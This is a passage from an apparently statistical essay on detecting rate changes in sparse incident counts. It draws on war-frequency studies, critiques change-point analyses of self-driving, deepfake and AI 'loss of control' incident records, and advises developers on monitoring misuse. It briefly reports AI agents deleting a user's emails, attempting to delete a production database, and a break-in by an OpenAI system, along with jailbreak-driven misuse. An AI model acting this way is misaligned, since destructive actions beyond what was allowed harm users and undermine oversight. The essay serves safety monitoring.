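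A method can also discard information. *Quickest Change Detection in Parametric Models With 1-Bit Measurements* (2026) considers an analyst who keeps only a yes-or-no answer about each observation, such as whether it exceeds a cut-off. The limit has the same form, but $D$ becomes the most information that such an answer can carry. If the rate doubles from one incident a month, recording only whether each month had any incident reduces $D$ from 0.386 to 0.136 and raises the formula's delay from 12 months to 35. With the best cut-off, three or more incidents, the delay is 20 months.

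Rank tests on monthly counts lose information in a similar way, but they lose less when incidents are rare. At a rate of one incident every six months, knowing only which months had an incident preserves about 85% of the information about a doubling of that rate. For a sparse record, ties are a less serious problem than the limit on how small the p-value can be when a test ranks only a few gaps between incidents.

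### Have large wars become rarer?

The record of wars between states presents much the same difficulty as a developer's incident record, and historians and political scientists have argued over it for years. There have been fewer large wars between states since the Second World War, a pattern known as the "long peace". *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates an analysis, first published in 2018, of whether this pattern could be due to chance.

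The record contains 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Clauset calls a war large if it ranks in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. The rate of large wars roughly halved, from one every 6.2 years up to 1939 (19 wars) to one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003 (five wars). A fall is harder to detect than a proportional rise because the evidence consists of events that don't happen. If large wars follow a Poisson process, 64 years at half the old rate typically produce evidence of only about 5 to 1 for the lower rate.

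Clauset kept the dates on which wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes, which breaks any link between date and size. In 62% of the simulated histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. Searching over all possible stretches makes finding such a lull much more likely. If someone had chosen 1940 as the dividing line in advance and large wars occurred at a constant rate, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 would fall after it would be about 10%.

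Clauset then extended the simulations to see how long the peace would have to last. If large wars continued at a rate of one every 12.8 years, the pattern would become statistically significant only about 100 years after 2003. With no large wars, it would do so only a few decades earlier. In an interview with the magazine Nautilus, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years, and said that a model with information about who was fighting, where and why might shorten that time.

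Failure to find a change does not mean that there was none. Clauset says that a dramatic shift is unlikely, but that the analysis can't rule out a change. A developer whose monitor raises no alarm over two years and four incidents is in a similar position, with even less evidence against a large shift.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) replied in *Statistical sightings of better angels* by using more information about each war. They modelled the battle deaths in all 95 wars, rather than counting the wars above a cut-off, and looked for a date when the distribution changed. The most likely date was 1950, when the Korean War began, and they concluded that the series had been less stable than earlier research suggested.

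Part of the disagreement is about method. In the doctoral thesis *Wars and Whales*, which discusses an earlier draft of the reply, Cunen (2018) explains that the procedure assumes one abrupt change and will estimate a date even if nothing changed. The evidence for a change came from a separate estimate of the shift's size, which compared the number of battle deaths exceeded by a quarter of wars before and after the break. Cunen found the shift significant but its date very uncertain, and wrote that a general test for any change should perhaps have come first. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have been in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference in the number killed was clear.

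So the reply obtained a stronger result by adding data on severity and a parametric model for it. This gain is legitimate if the model is right. The reply also answers a somewhat different question from Clauset's, since wars could become less deadly without becoming less frequent.

The choice of exposure can also determine whether a change appears in the data. Clauset warns that dividing deaths by world population will nearly always make war appear to decline, because population has grown so much. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries has the same effect, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of countries. Either rate might be a sensible measure of some risk, but each assumes a particular relation between exposure and war. A developer who divides incidents by conversations makes the same kind of assumption, even though one agent session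 may carry more risk than a thousand chats.

### Counting less serious events

When serious incidents are too rare, also counting minor incidents and near misses helps if their rate rises too, but can otherwise hide the change. Suppose a service has one serious incident every six months and two minor ones a month. If both rates double, the combined count carries 13 times as much information per month about the change as the serious count alone. But if only the serious rate doubles, the combined rate rises by less than 8%, and the combined count carries about a tenth as much information as the serious count alone.

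*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* describes the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's finding that a single curve relates the frequency of wars to their severity, with no statistical dividing line between minor wars and catastrophes. If AI incidents followed a fixed curve like this, a developer could count the minor ones and infer the rate of the serious ones.

The war data should be interpreted cautiously because Clauset's fitted curve covers only the 51 of the 95 wars that had at least 7,061 deaths, and if Nygård and colleagues are right, the curve shifted around 1950. Counting wars of every size would have given four times as many events as counting only the large ones, but could have missed a change in how deadly wars were.

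For AI, we mostly lack the data to compare minor incidents with serious ones. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded no catastrophes, so its data can't show whether minor misbehaviour rises and falls with them. Unreliable severity ratings, like those in MIT's pilot, also make the comparison hard even where both kinds of incident exist. A near miss seems most useful when it shares a specific mechanism with the harm. If an agent tries to delete a production database and fails only because of a permission setting, the developer learns something about the risk of deletion but very little about whether people are using the service to plan violence.

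### Pooling products or firms

Combining records from several services helps under the same condition. If ten services each have one incident every six months, their combined record provides ten times as much information as a single service's record about a doubling that affects them all, such as one that a new jailbreak that works on every major model might cause. If the rate doubles at only one service, however, the pooled count provides about an eighth as much information as that service's own record. Monitoring each service separately avoids this loss, but it raises about ten times as many false alarms unless each monitor has a stricter threshold.

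The evidence from existing pooled data is mixed. Pooling helped Groen and colleagues find a possible break in British inflation. But the pooled CyberTipline figures for AI in 2025 mostly reflected Amazon's screening rather than risk across the industry.

Shared causes also reduce the gain from pooling. If the same jailbreak produces one incident at each of ten firms, the pooled record has ten incidents but perhaps only one independent cause. Pooling still makes the change easier to see, but the usual Poisson calculation would greatly overstate the evidence for a lasting rise.

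### Sampling conversations for review

A developer can also choose conversations at random and have people or a classifier review them. This avoids several problems with incident reports, because the exposure is known, every conversation has the same chance of selection, and press attention can't affect the count.

Sampling can't measure very rare harms directly. If there is one serious incident per 60 million conversations, reviewers who read 10,000 a month would find one every 500 years on average. They therefore have to count something more common. If they choose a type of violation that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, they will find about ten a month, and the formula gives a delay of about five weeks in detecting a doubling. But the result applies only to those violations, which may have no stable relation to the rare harm.

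Review errors can cancel most of the gain. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag nine harmless conversations for every real violation. A doubling of real violations then raises the number of flags by only 10%, and the formula requires about 1,090 flagged conversations instead of 25, which lengthens the wait from five weeks to ten months.

Amazon's reports are a more extreme case because 99.60% of them were false positives. A doubling of the real cases would raise the total by 0.4%, and detecting that rise would take around 600,000 reports. Amazon filed that many in about half a year. The more serious problem is that a 0.4% rise in false positives would look the same, so even millions of reports would not distinguish the two without a second review of a random sample.

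## What happened when change-point tests were run on AI incident records?

For most AI harms, nobody keeps a more complete record that an analyst could use to check a change found in incident data. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also report how many miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to test how well change-point methods work on incidents gathered from the news.

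### News reports against mandatory reports

The researchers took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. No month had more than four incidents, and 57% had none. The DMV series, which they compared with the news from January 2019 onward, has up to 22 collisions a month.

The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which is not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa (agreement beyond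 chance) of 0.062.

They conclude that statistical methods can't use news incidents alone to recover the pattern in the mandatory reports. This is probably true, but several features of the comparison exaggerate how much the two sources disagree.

Abraham and colleagues report an overlap of 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. Their agreement figure of 15.3% also uses the longer length, since it corresponds to 13 months out of 85. An 85-month series starting in January 2019 would end in January 2026, eleven months after the news series stops. Their software enters a zero for any month without an incident, so the comparison may include eleven months in which the news count is zero only because the data had ended.

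The phases also had no chance of matching in 46 of the 85 months. The news series has no incidents in those months, so the rules label them "no evidenced occurrence", a label that no month in the DMV series has. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is still poor agreement, but it is better than a kappa of 0.062 suggests.

The two records also cover different kinds of incidents. The news series includes crashes of Teslas under human supervision, a wildfire linked to the navigation app Waze, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. California's reports on self-driving tests don't have to include any of these.

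The largest problem is the sparsity of the news series, which has about 0.8 incidents a month in recent years, compared with roughly ten collisions a month in the DMV series. If journalists had covered one collision in twelve at random, and the DMV counts have a standard deviation of about 5, which would fit their range, the correlation between the two series would be only about 0.4. The measured correlation of 0.123 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.3, all below 0.4, so press coverage was probably selective, but random coverage would also have produced a weak correlation.

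The researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same analysis on a random one-twelfth of the DMV collisions. If the phases and change points disappeared, the cause would be too few events rather than journalists' preferences.

### Change points on a five-month grid

Abraham and colleagues searched both series for change points with PELT, which finds the set of changes with the lowest total loss. They measured loss as the squared distance of each month's count from its segment's average. This measure suits normally distributed data with constant variance and gives no distribution-free guarantee about false alarms.

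Abraham and colleagues used explicitly parametric models in other parts of the analysis: a log-normal distribution for reporting delays, a negative binomial for trends, and a hidden Markov model, which assumes the counts come from a few unobserved states, each with its own normal distribution. The hidden Markov model failed on the self-driving data because the counts take only five values and the fitted distributions shrank towards single points. They acknowledge this and suggest a Poisson version for future work.

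Here are the change points from the two searches, with two dates that the researchers later identified by reading the news reports themselves:

| DMV collisions | News incidents | Researchers' reading of the news |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | | |
| February 2021 | February 2021 | |
| December 2021 | | June 2022 |
| | October 2022 | |
| August 2023 | | October 2023 |
| November 2024 | November 2024 | |

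Only two of the five changes in the mandatory series appear in the news series. This isn't surprising, because some of the DMV changes are only ten months apart, and the news series would contain about eight incidents in that time. Even a CUSUM given both rates needs about 15 events to detect a doubling of the rate when it is set to average one false alarm per 120 baseline events.

All the dates in the first two columns are a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the software apparently considered only every fifth month as a possible change point. This would explain why it placed the DMV change in August 2023, although Abraham and colleagues link that change to the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended its operations in October. August is the closest month to October that the software would have considered. When the researchers searched Cruise's own collisions, apparently without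 this restriction, they found the change in October, as collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none.

The grid also makes the two matching dates less surprising, because it leaves only about 14 possible dates in the overlap. If the news series had three change points placed at random among those dates, at least two would match the DMV's five more than a quarter of the time.

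The number of change points depends on the penalty for adding one. The researchers chose the penalty for the self-driving data partly by how well the results matched known events, so a match with those events is weak evidence that the method works. The penalty was also low. By a rough calculation, if they standardised the counts first, it would produce at least one false change point in about half of all records where nothing had changed. The researchers could have measured how often this happens by shuffling the months and repeating the search.

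The mileage data are of limited help in explaining the number of incidents. The 48 months with mileage figures had 39 news incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell slightly, which Abraham and colleagues take as a sign that growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents. But the fall could easily be chance ($p = 0.274$), and the incidents come from several states while the miles come only from California. In a negative binomial fit to all 128 months, incidents increased by 44% for every 37 months, but most of those months have no mileage figures.

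### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude from these results that expert panels should decide which phase a type of incident is in, using counts and statistical tests as one source of information among several. Public health agencies worked this way during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were late and incomplete but governments still had to act.

To show what experts could add, Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving reports, leaving out those about Teslas because a human was supervising the car. They identified three turning points: the first Waymo incident (February 2016), a Cruise collision that marked the company's expansion (June 2022), and Cruise's withdrawal (October 2023). They say in their abstract that expert reading finds turning points that the statistical tests miss.

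The first turning point came before the DMV comparison begins. The other two fall six months and two months after the DMV changes they supposedly match. If we allow a gap of up to six months, the experts' reading and the statistical search of the news each match two of the five DMV changes. The experts' two are arguably more useful because they come with an explanation. But the researchers who read the news reports had DMV results to compare them with, though they say they deliberately left out company safety data. No independent panel took part, and nobody tested whether other experts would choose the same events.

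Their reading also assumes that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. A panel that starts from this assumption can't discover that the cars have become more dangerous, which a monitor is meant to detect. Abraham and colleagues themselves say that the exercise identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

Experts can still help by identifying which incidents belong together. When the researchers counted Cruise's collisions separately, an ordinary change-point search found the month of the suspension. Using experts to choose the series and a test to find the change would probably work better than using either alone.

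### A break in the deepfake record

No mandatory record exists for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues could not check their second analysis in the same way. They took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. A negative binomial model predicted each month's count from three things: a curved trend over time, Google searches for "deepfake", and the availability of deepfake tools. They measured availability by the stars that users gave eight software projects on the website GitHub, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. They then ran PELT on the residuals,

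$$\log\frac{y_t}{\hat\mu_t},$$

where $y_t$ is the number of incidents in month $t$, adjusted for late reports, and $\hat\mu_t$ is the model's prediction. The main result was a break in March 2022, after which the residuals stayed above their long-run average for 43 months.

Nobody needs a model to see that the count rose. The first 60 months contain about 14 incidents and the last 43 contain about 280. The harder questions are when the risk changed and why, and here the answer depends on the researchers' choices:

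| Version of the analysis | Date of the main rise |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | March 2022 |
| Lower penalty, giving five segments | January 2023 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 24 months, rerun | September 2021 |

The last row uses the same half-life and penalty as the main analysis but gives a different date and four segments instead of three. Abraham and colleagues point out that every version shows a quiet period followed by a lasting rise. However, the dates span 16 months, and the change points again lie on a five-month grid.

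The explanation for the March 2022 break doesn't fit the date. Abraham and colleagues say the break coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But in their appendix, they say Roop set off the "2023 viral explosion", at least nine months later. The raw counts also surged in 2023.

The researchers' choice of dispersion parameter also favoured finding a break. They used 1.5, although the data were over 200,000 times as likely with 0.5. They rejected 0.5 because it left the residuals too smooth for the change-point search, which is not a sound reason to choose a model. They did check that the quiet-then-elevated pattern survived at 0.5.

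The residuals are hard to interpret for two further reasons. More than 40 of the first 60 months had no incidents, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so how low the early years look depends on the value substituted for zero. The months from February to September 2025 had the most incidents, 13.2 a month, but their residuals in the five-segment version are close to average because the model predicted such high counts. Whether deepfake risk has returned to normal therefore depends largely on whether GitHub stars are a good measure of exposure.

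Abraham and colleagues tested 22 policies and report that risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, with a p-value of 0.002 after correcting for multiple tests. They used a t-test to compare the three months before the change with the three months after. At the rate of that period, each three-month window would contain about one incident. A permutation test on three months against three can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, whatever the counts are, so the significance comes from the t-test's assumption of a normal distribution.

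### The Observatory's first month and last month

The Loss of Control Observatory has far more incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first 32 days of their study, which had 65 incidents, with the last 32 days, which had 319. The average rose from about 2 a day to about 10.

They ran the Mann-Whitney test on the daily counts. With 32 days on each side, there are $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ pairs of an early and a late day. The statistic $U$ counts the pairs in which the late day had more incidents (a tie counts as half), so its maximum is 1,024. $U$ was 1,017, and the p-value was about five in a trillion.

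The choice of which months to compare can't explain a result this strong. The first and last months are a natural comparison, and even a search through every pair of non-overlapping 32-day periods would involve only 4,005 pairs. Multiplying the p-value by 4,005 to correct for such a search still leaves it at about two in a hundred million.

The comparison leaves out the 88 days in between, which had 314 incidents. Steady exponential growth from 2 to 10 a day would have produced about 415. The increase therefore seems to have come late, possibly as a jump. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the first month against the last and fitted a steady trend, but did not search for a change point, so their tests don't show when the rate changed.

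Dependence between days is a more serious problem. The p-value relies on the 64 days being exchangeable if nothing had changed. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts over 17 days, which the researchers merged into a single incident. But other users may have posted separate incidents because they had just read about that one. Merging can't remove these, and a wave of them would raise the count for weeks.

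If the days within a week depend on one another but the weeks are independent, the test compares about four early weeks with four late ones. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then $2/70$, or 0.029. If a single cause can raise the count for a whole month, there are effectively two observations, and no test could find a significant change. The increase in reported incidents is real in every case, but the p-value of five in a trillion greatly overstates the evidence that the underlying process has changed permanently.

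Product launches could be such a cause. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine launches or groups of launches during the study, including OpenClaw and several new coding agents. Four were in November 2025 and four in February or March 2026. Each launch could have simultaneously changed how agents behaved, how many people used them and how much users talked about them.

The two comparison series of posts on X grew only 1.7-fold and 1.3-fold, but they can't separate these effects because neither measures agent use.

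The researchers also fitted a Poisson regression to all 152 days. Incidents grew by about 47% a month, or about 27% after adjusting for the two comparison series, so the volume of posts accounts for more than a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The adjusted trend had a p-value of $6.6 \times 10^{-10}$ under the Poisson model and 0.006 under a negative binomial model. The variance was 1.8 times what a Poisson model allows. A simple correction for that would leave the trend 4.6 standard errors from zero, but the negative binomial p-value corresponds to only about 2.7, so that model seems to have allowed for considerably more variation than the researchers observed.

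### From June to July 2026

The Observatory's later figures help test how much the assumed variation matters. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. Under a Poisson model, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{158+306} = 21.5$, so the rise of 148 is 6.9 standard errors and would almost never happen by chance.

If the variance is $\phi$ times the mean, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\phi}$:

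| Variance divided by mean | Where the figure comes from | Size of the rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisson model | 6.9 |
| 1.8 | Daily counts, October 2025 to March 2026 | 5.1 |
| 12 | Value that makes the rise borderline | 2.0 |
| 31 | Three monthly counts: 319, 158 and 306 | 1.2 |

Abraham and colleagues report ratios of 12 to 14 for their two data sets, but these don't match their other results. The ratio was 1.2 for self-driving incidents counted by the date they happened, and a similar measure for deepfakes, calculated after fitting the model, was 1.85. The higher figures may come from an earlier analysis that used the dates of news reports, where one event can produce dozens of entries.

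In the Observatory's data, whether the rise in incidents from June to July is evidence of a change depends on whether we measure variation by day or by month. Daily counts vary only slightly more than a Poisson model predicts, and by that measure the evidence for a change is overwhelming. But the daily measure comes from a model that already includes a trend, and it ignores causes that raise or lower the count for weeks. The monthly measure includes those causes. The last 32 days of the original study had 319 incidents, June had 158 and July had 306, and the variance of these three counts is about 31 times their mean. If the series normally varies this much, a rise of 148 is unremarkable.

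The figure of 31 is very uncertain because it rests on three counts. Two of those are the counts under test, so a lasting change in July would inflate the estimate. The rate was higher in July than in June, but it had halved between March and June and could double again without anything new having happened. Deciding whether July began a lasting change would take several more months of data from the same collection process.

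The subject also drew unusual attention in July, and OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in by one of its systems may have led more users to post their own cases. Comparing incidents with the number of posts, the best part of the original study, would help check this, but Sina gives only the incident counts for June and July.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of model. July looks like a surge compared with June, but not compared with the 32 days to 12 March. News coverage, such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), nevertheless presented the summer figures as unprecedented. According to Sina, the Observatory recorded 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, against an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. If the March peak was also a 30-day average, it represents about 315 incidents. The new record is 23 higher, a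 difference of less than one standard error even under the Poisson model.

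## How could a developer set up a monitor for sparse incident counts?

Unlike the Loss of Control Observatory and the news databases, a developer that monitors its own service knows how many conversations took place and can change how it collects data if the data turn out to be misleading. Most of the work comes before any statistical test. Zwetsloot and colleagues quote Harold Dodge, who worked with the inventor of the control chart: "Statistical quality control is 90% engineering and 10% statistics."

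### Measuring time in conversations

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, used to judge its reliability by the total time that customers' rented machines were down. Pandey, Dang and colleagues explain in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) that this total grows with the business even if reliability stays the same, so Azure switched to the number of interruptions per 100 machine-years. The equivalent for a chat service is confirmed cases per 10 million conversations. If agents are riskier than chatbots and their use is growing faster, the developer needs a separate total for each, because a combined total would hide the shift toward agents.

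Suppose reviewers confirm four cases of some misuse in a service's first 40 million conversations and five in the next 10 million. The observed rate has risen fivefold. The exposure-adjusted conditional test takes the nine cases as given and considers only where they fell. If the rate is constant and the cases are independent, each has a probability of $10/50 = 0.2$ of falling in the later period. With $n$ cases in total, $k$ of them late, and exposures $E_1$ and $E_2$, the p-value for a rise is

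$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^j(1-q)^{n-j}, \qquad q=\frac{E_2}{E_1+E_2}.$$

For five or more of nine, this gives 0.020. Like the earlier conditional tests, this test needs no baseline rate. *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) traces it to Przyborowski and Wilenski in 1940. Azure uses the test to compare machines that have received a software update with machines that haven't.

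Measuring time in days could have badly distorted the result. If the first 40 million conversations took 18 months and the next 10 million took only two, $q$ would be 0.1 and the p-value 0.0009, but more than nine-tenths of the result's apparent strength would come from growth in use.

### Looking once and looking often

The p-value of 0.020 is correct if the developer chose the 40 million mark in advance, perhaps because a new model launched at that point, and tests once. *Exact Tests for Offline Changepoint Detection in Multichannel Binary and Count Data* (2020) describes a version of the test that tries every possible split and remains exact. If the developer divides the record into five blocks of 10 million conversations and searches for the best split, the p-value rises to 0.030.

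Repeated testing weakens the evidence much more. With an alarm level of 0.02, monthly tests could have up to a 22% chance of a false alarm within a year. The simplest correction is to divide the total acceptable chance of a false alarm equally among the planned tests. With a 5% total and 12 tests, each test gets 0.42%, and the developer in the example would need seven late cases instead of five to raise an alarm. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes a more flexible scheme, in which the share used at each test depends on how much of the planned information has been collected.

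This kind of budget needs a planned end. For open-ended monitoring, the developer can instead use a CUSUM or an e-detector and choose an average run length. Zwetsloot and colleagues say this choice should depend on the consequences of false alarms and missed changes, although most research uses 200 or 370 observations. Their example is a monitor for mosquitoes that carry dengue, with an average of 120 months between false alarms.

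The developer can also test the monitor on old data before relying on it. In 2003, researchers building a US vaccine monitor reconstructed what it would have shown if the records had arrived weekly. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the monitor identified the known link between a rotavirus vaccine and a dangerous bowel blockage fairly easily. A developer probably has no past change that is as well established as this link, but it could add invented cases to old records and see how long the monitor takes to detect the increase.

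### When the classifier changes

When an improved classifier raises the count, the cleanest remedy is to run it on the old conversations and have reviewers check what it flags, preferably without knowing the dates. If the developer installed a new classifier at the 40 million mark and it finds three more cases in the earlier conversations, then five of 12 cases fall after that mark instead of five of nine, and the p-value rises from 0.020 to 0.073.

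This remedy requires the old conversations, which the developer may have deleted. Sidhu and colleagues point out that keeping as little user data as possible can limit the detail available for tracing an incident later.

If the old conversations are gone, the developer can run both classifiers on new traffic and continue the old series with the old one. If the old classifier catches only three of the five late cases, the fair comparison uses three late cases out of seven in total, which gives a p-value of 0.15. Keeping all five and scaling up the earlier count to match would be little more than a guess, because three catches out of five are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The developer could measure the catch rate more precisely by planting test conversations, as long as they resemble real misuse.

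### Several cases from one campaign

If one person or one jailbreak caused several cases, the developer can count campaigns instead of cases and date each campaign by its first case. If two of the five late cases belong to the same campaign, four of eight campaigns are late and the p-value is 0.056. If three do, three of seven are late and the p-value is 0.15. The developer has to apply the same merging rule to the earlier period, where the evidence linking cases may be harder to find. It should also keep the raw case count, because a campaign that grows from three victims to 300 still counts as one.

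When nobody can tell which cases are related, the developer can shuffle blocks of conversations. Suppose it divides the 50 million conversations into 20 blocks of 2.5 million, and the four early cases fall in four different blocks. The p-value is the share of shuffles that put at least five cases in the last four blocks:

| Late cases in each of the last four blocks | p-value |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.007 |
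| 3, 2, 0, 0 | 0.051 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 |

The first p-value is below 0.020 because the cases are spread slightly more evenly than independent cases usually are. In the last row, all the evidence comes from a single block, which had a one in five chance of falling in the later period. Blocks also have to be longer than the clusters. If campaigns tend to last for 10 million conversations, the record contains only five blocks, and the p-value cannot be below 0.20.

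Pandey and colleagues are less concerned about clustering. They applied the conditional test to simulated negative binomial counts and compared it with a test designed for that distribution and given the true dispersion parameter. The two tests had nearly the same trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. This suggests that a developer can keep the conditional test and set a stricter threshold, but finding the right threshold requires knowing how strongly the cases cluster.

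In their simulations, when the underlying rate varied randomly between observation periods, lengthening a single period never reduced the chance of missing a real increase below about 34%, but adding more periods reduced it to zero. They therefore treat the waiting time calculated from a Poisson model as a minimum.

### Late reports and comparison series

The developer should date each case by when it happened. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft form for serious incidents has separate fields for the start, end and detection of an incident, though it doesn't define them. They also mention a scheme in which reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

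Dating cases this way leaves the most recent period incomplete. If nearly all past cases surfaced within 60 days, the developer can wait 60 days before testing each period, which delays every detection by 60 days, or it can test sooner and correct the exposure. For example, if the developer estimates from past cases that only 60% of the cases from the last 10 million conversations have surfaced, it counts that period as 6 million conversations. Then $q = 6/46$, and the p-value falls from 0.020 to 0.003.

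*Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* made a similar correction in monthly tests of 15 health outcomes in American children, adjusting the expected rates for the time needed to process medical claims. The correction introduces an error if reviewers have become faster. For example, if all the late cases had already surfaced, the correct p-value would still be 0.020.

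A *comparison series* can correct for distortions that nobody has measured. It should pass through the same classifier, reviewers and reporting channels as the main series, but the suspected cause should not affect it. If the developer suspects a new jailbreak for writing malware, the comparison series might count confirmed spam campaigns, provided that the jailbreak doesn't help spammers too.

Suppose reviewers confirmed 20 spam campaigns in the first 40 million conversations and 10 in the next 10 million, so the rate of spam appears to have doubled. The developer can use Fisher's exact test to compare this split with the split of malware cases, four early and five late. The p-value is 0.21, because better detection could explain much of the rise in both. If the spam rate had stayed level, with five late campaigns, the p-value would be 0.060. That is still three times the original 0.020,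 because the test estimates the normal split from 25 spam campaigns instead of taking it from a known number of conversations. The developer doesn't need to know the exposure, though, since it affects both series equally.

Vaccine researchers use comparison groups in a similar way. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes a study in which Nelson and colleagues (2023) checked their monitoring results against data from people who came for routine medical visits during the same period.

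### Many harms and many products

A developer that tracks 20 kinds of harm on five products has 100 series to monitor. If each monitor has an average run length of 200 months, one of them will raise a false alarm about every two months.

The usual standards for multiple tests don't fit open-ended monitoring. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that even if nothing ever changes, a monitor with a finite average run length eventually raises a false alarm, so a developer who waits for the first alarm and reports it would report only false changes. They propose dividing the error by the expected monitoring time, which they call *error over patience*. A developer who will report within $H$ months and accepts an error of $q$ runs the monitors at level $q/H$.

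A developer can use e-detectors to monitor $K$ series over $H$ months with either of two rules. The simpler rule raises an alarm for any series whose evidence reaches $KH/q$, which limits the expected number of false alarms to $q$. With 100 series, 24 months and $q = 0.1$, the threshold is 24,000, compared with 240 for one series on its own. The other rule reports $r$ series together if each reaches $KH/(qr)$, so two series need 12,000 each and ten need 2,400 each. This rule limits the expected *share* of false alarms among the reported series. Both rules allow the series to depend on one another, but each bet must have no expected profit, even for a gambler who can see all the series.

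The stricter threshold delays detection considerably when events are rare. When the rate rises fivefold from one incident every six months, the bet described earlier typically grows by 72% a month. Raising the threshold from 240 to 24,000 therefore adds about eight and a half months, or seven incidents, to the delay.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 series of normally distributed data over 400 periods. The separate monitors allowed for the length of monitoring but not for the number of series:

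| Rule | Chance of any false alarm when nothing changes | Periods to identify 80% of 10 changed series | Periods to identify 80% of 50 changed series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |
| Same threshold for every series | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Lower threshold when several series change | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

The second adjusted rule recovers much of the lost speed, especially when many series change together, as they might after a jailbreak that works on every product. But it can't make up for a lack of events. In another simulation, half the series had Poisson counts averaging about one event every seven periods, close to the invented baseline of one every six months. Changes in many of those series were still undetected 100 periods after the rate rose by at least 75%.

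A developer can shorten the detection delay for the harms it fears most by dividing the error budget unequally. If two of the 100 series get half the budget between them, their thresholds fall from 24,000 to 960, and they detect the fivefold rise about six months sooner. The thresholds for the other 98 rise to about 47,000, which delays detection by little more than a month in each.

If the developer only needs to know whether any series has changed, it can usually get an alarm sooner by pooling evidence across all of them. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* describes a simple method that runs a CUSUM on each series and raises an alarm when the sum of the CUSUM statistics reaches a threshold. It works even if the series change at different times.

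Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection*, look instead for an excess of small p-values. If nothing has changed, about five of 100 series should have p-values below 0.05, so 12 would be suspicious even if none was convincing alone. The method also lists the series that may have changed. However, the theory assumes normally distributed data and a very large number of series. P-values from sparse counts behave differently; for example, a series with no incidents has a p-value of exactly 1.

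When several alarms go off together, the developer has to decide which to investigate first. Ranking them by raw rate would favour the smallest products. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a computer that hosts ten rented machines for ten days. It would normally have a 97% chance of no interruptions in that time, but a single interruption would make its rate look 36 times the average. Azure ranks such small groups by p-value instead. P-values don't measure severity, so a developer would also need to rank the harms by how serious they are.

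### Fixed thresholds

Many engineering teams use a simpler rule. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at Microsoft that raises a high-severity incident whenever more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes. The incidents in the study were mostly failures such as outages and slow responses.

An alert that fires when the hourly failure rate exceeds 4% works well if the service handles many calls. With 10,000 calls an hour and a normal failure rate of 2%, chance alone would almost never trigger it. With 50 calls an hour, three failures are enough, and the monitor would give nearly two false alarms a day. A fixed threshold also checks each hour separately, so on a busy service a lasting rise from 1% to 3% would never trigger it. For a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations, no hourly percentage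 threshold is useful.

In this study, 11.0% of the generative AI incidents that monitors detected were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The study also found, as cited earlier, that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in the other services. These figures don't show that fixed thresholds were to blame. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and users are often the first to notice a bad answer. A change-point monitor on the same failure counts would have missed those answers too, so a developer needs a way for people to report problems whichever test it uses.

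### Running two monitors

A Poisson monitor is worth running beside a distribution-free one when the developer knows the baseline well, for example from years of experience with a similar product. It is also useful when exposure changes a lot from month to month, because shuffling months does not account for those changes.

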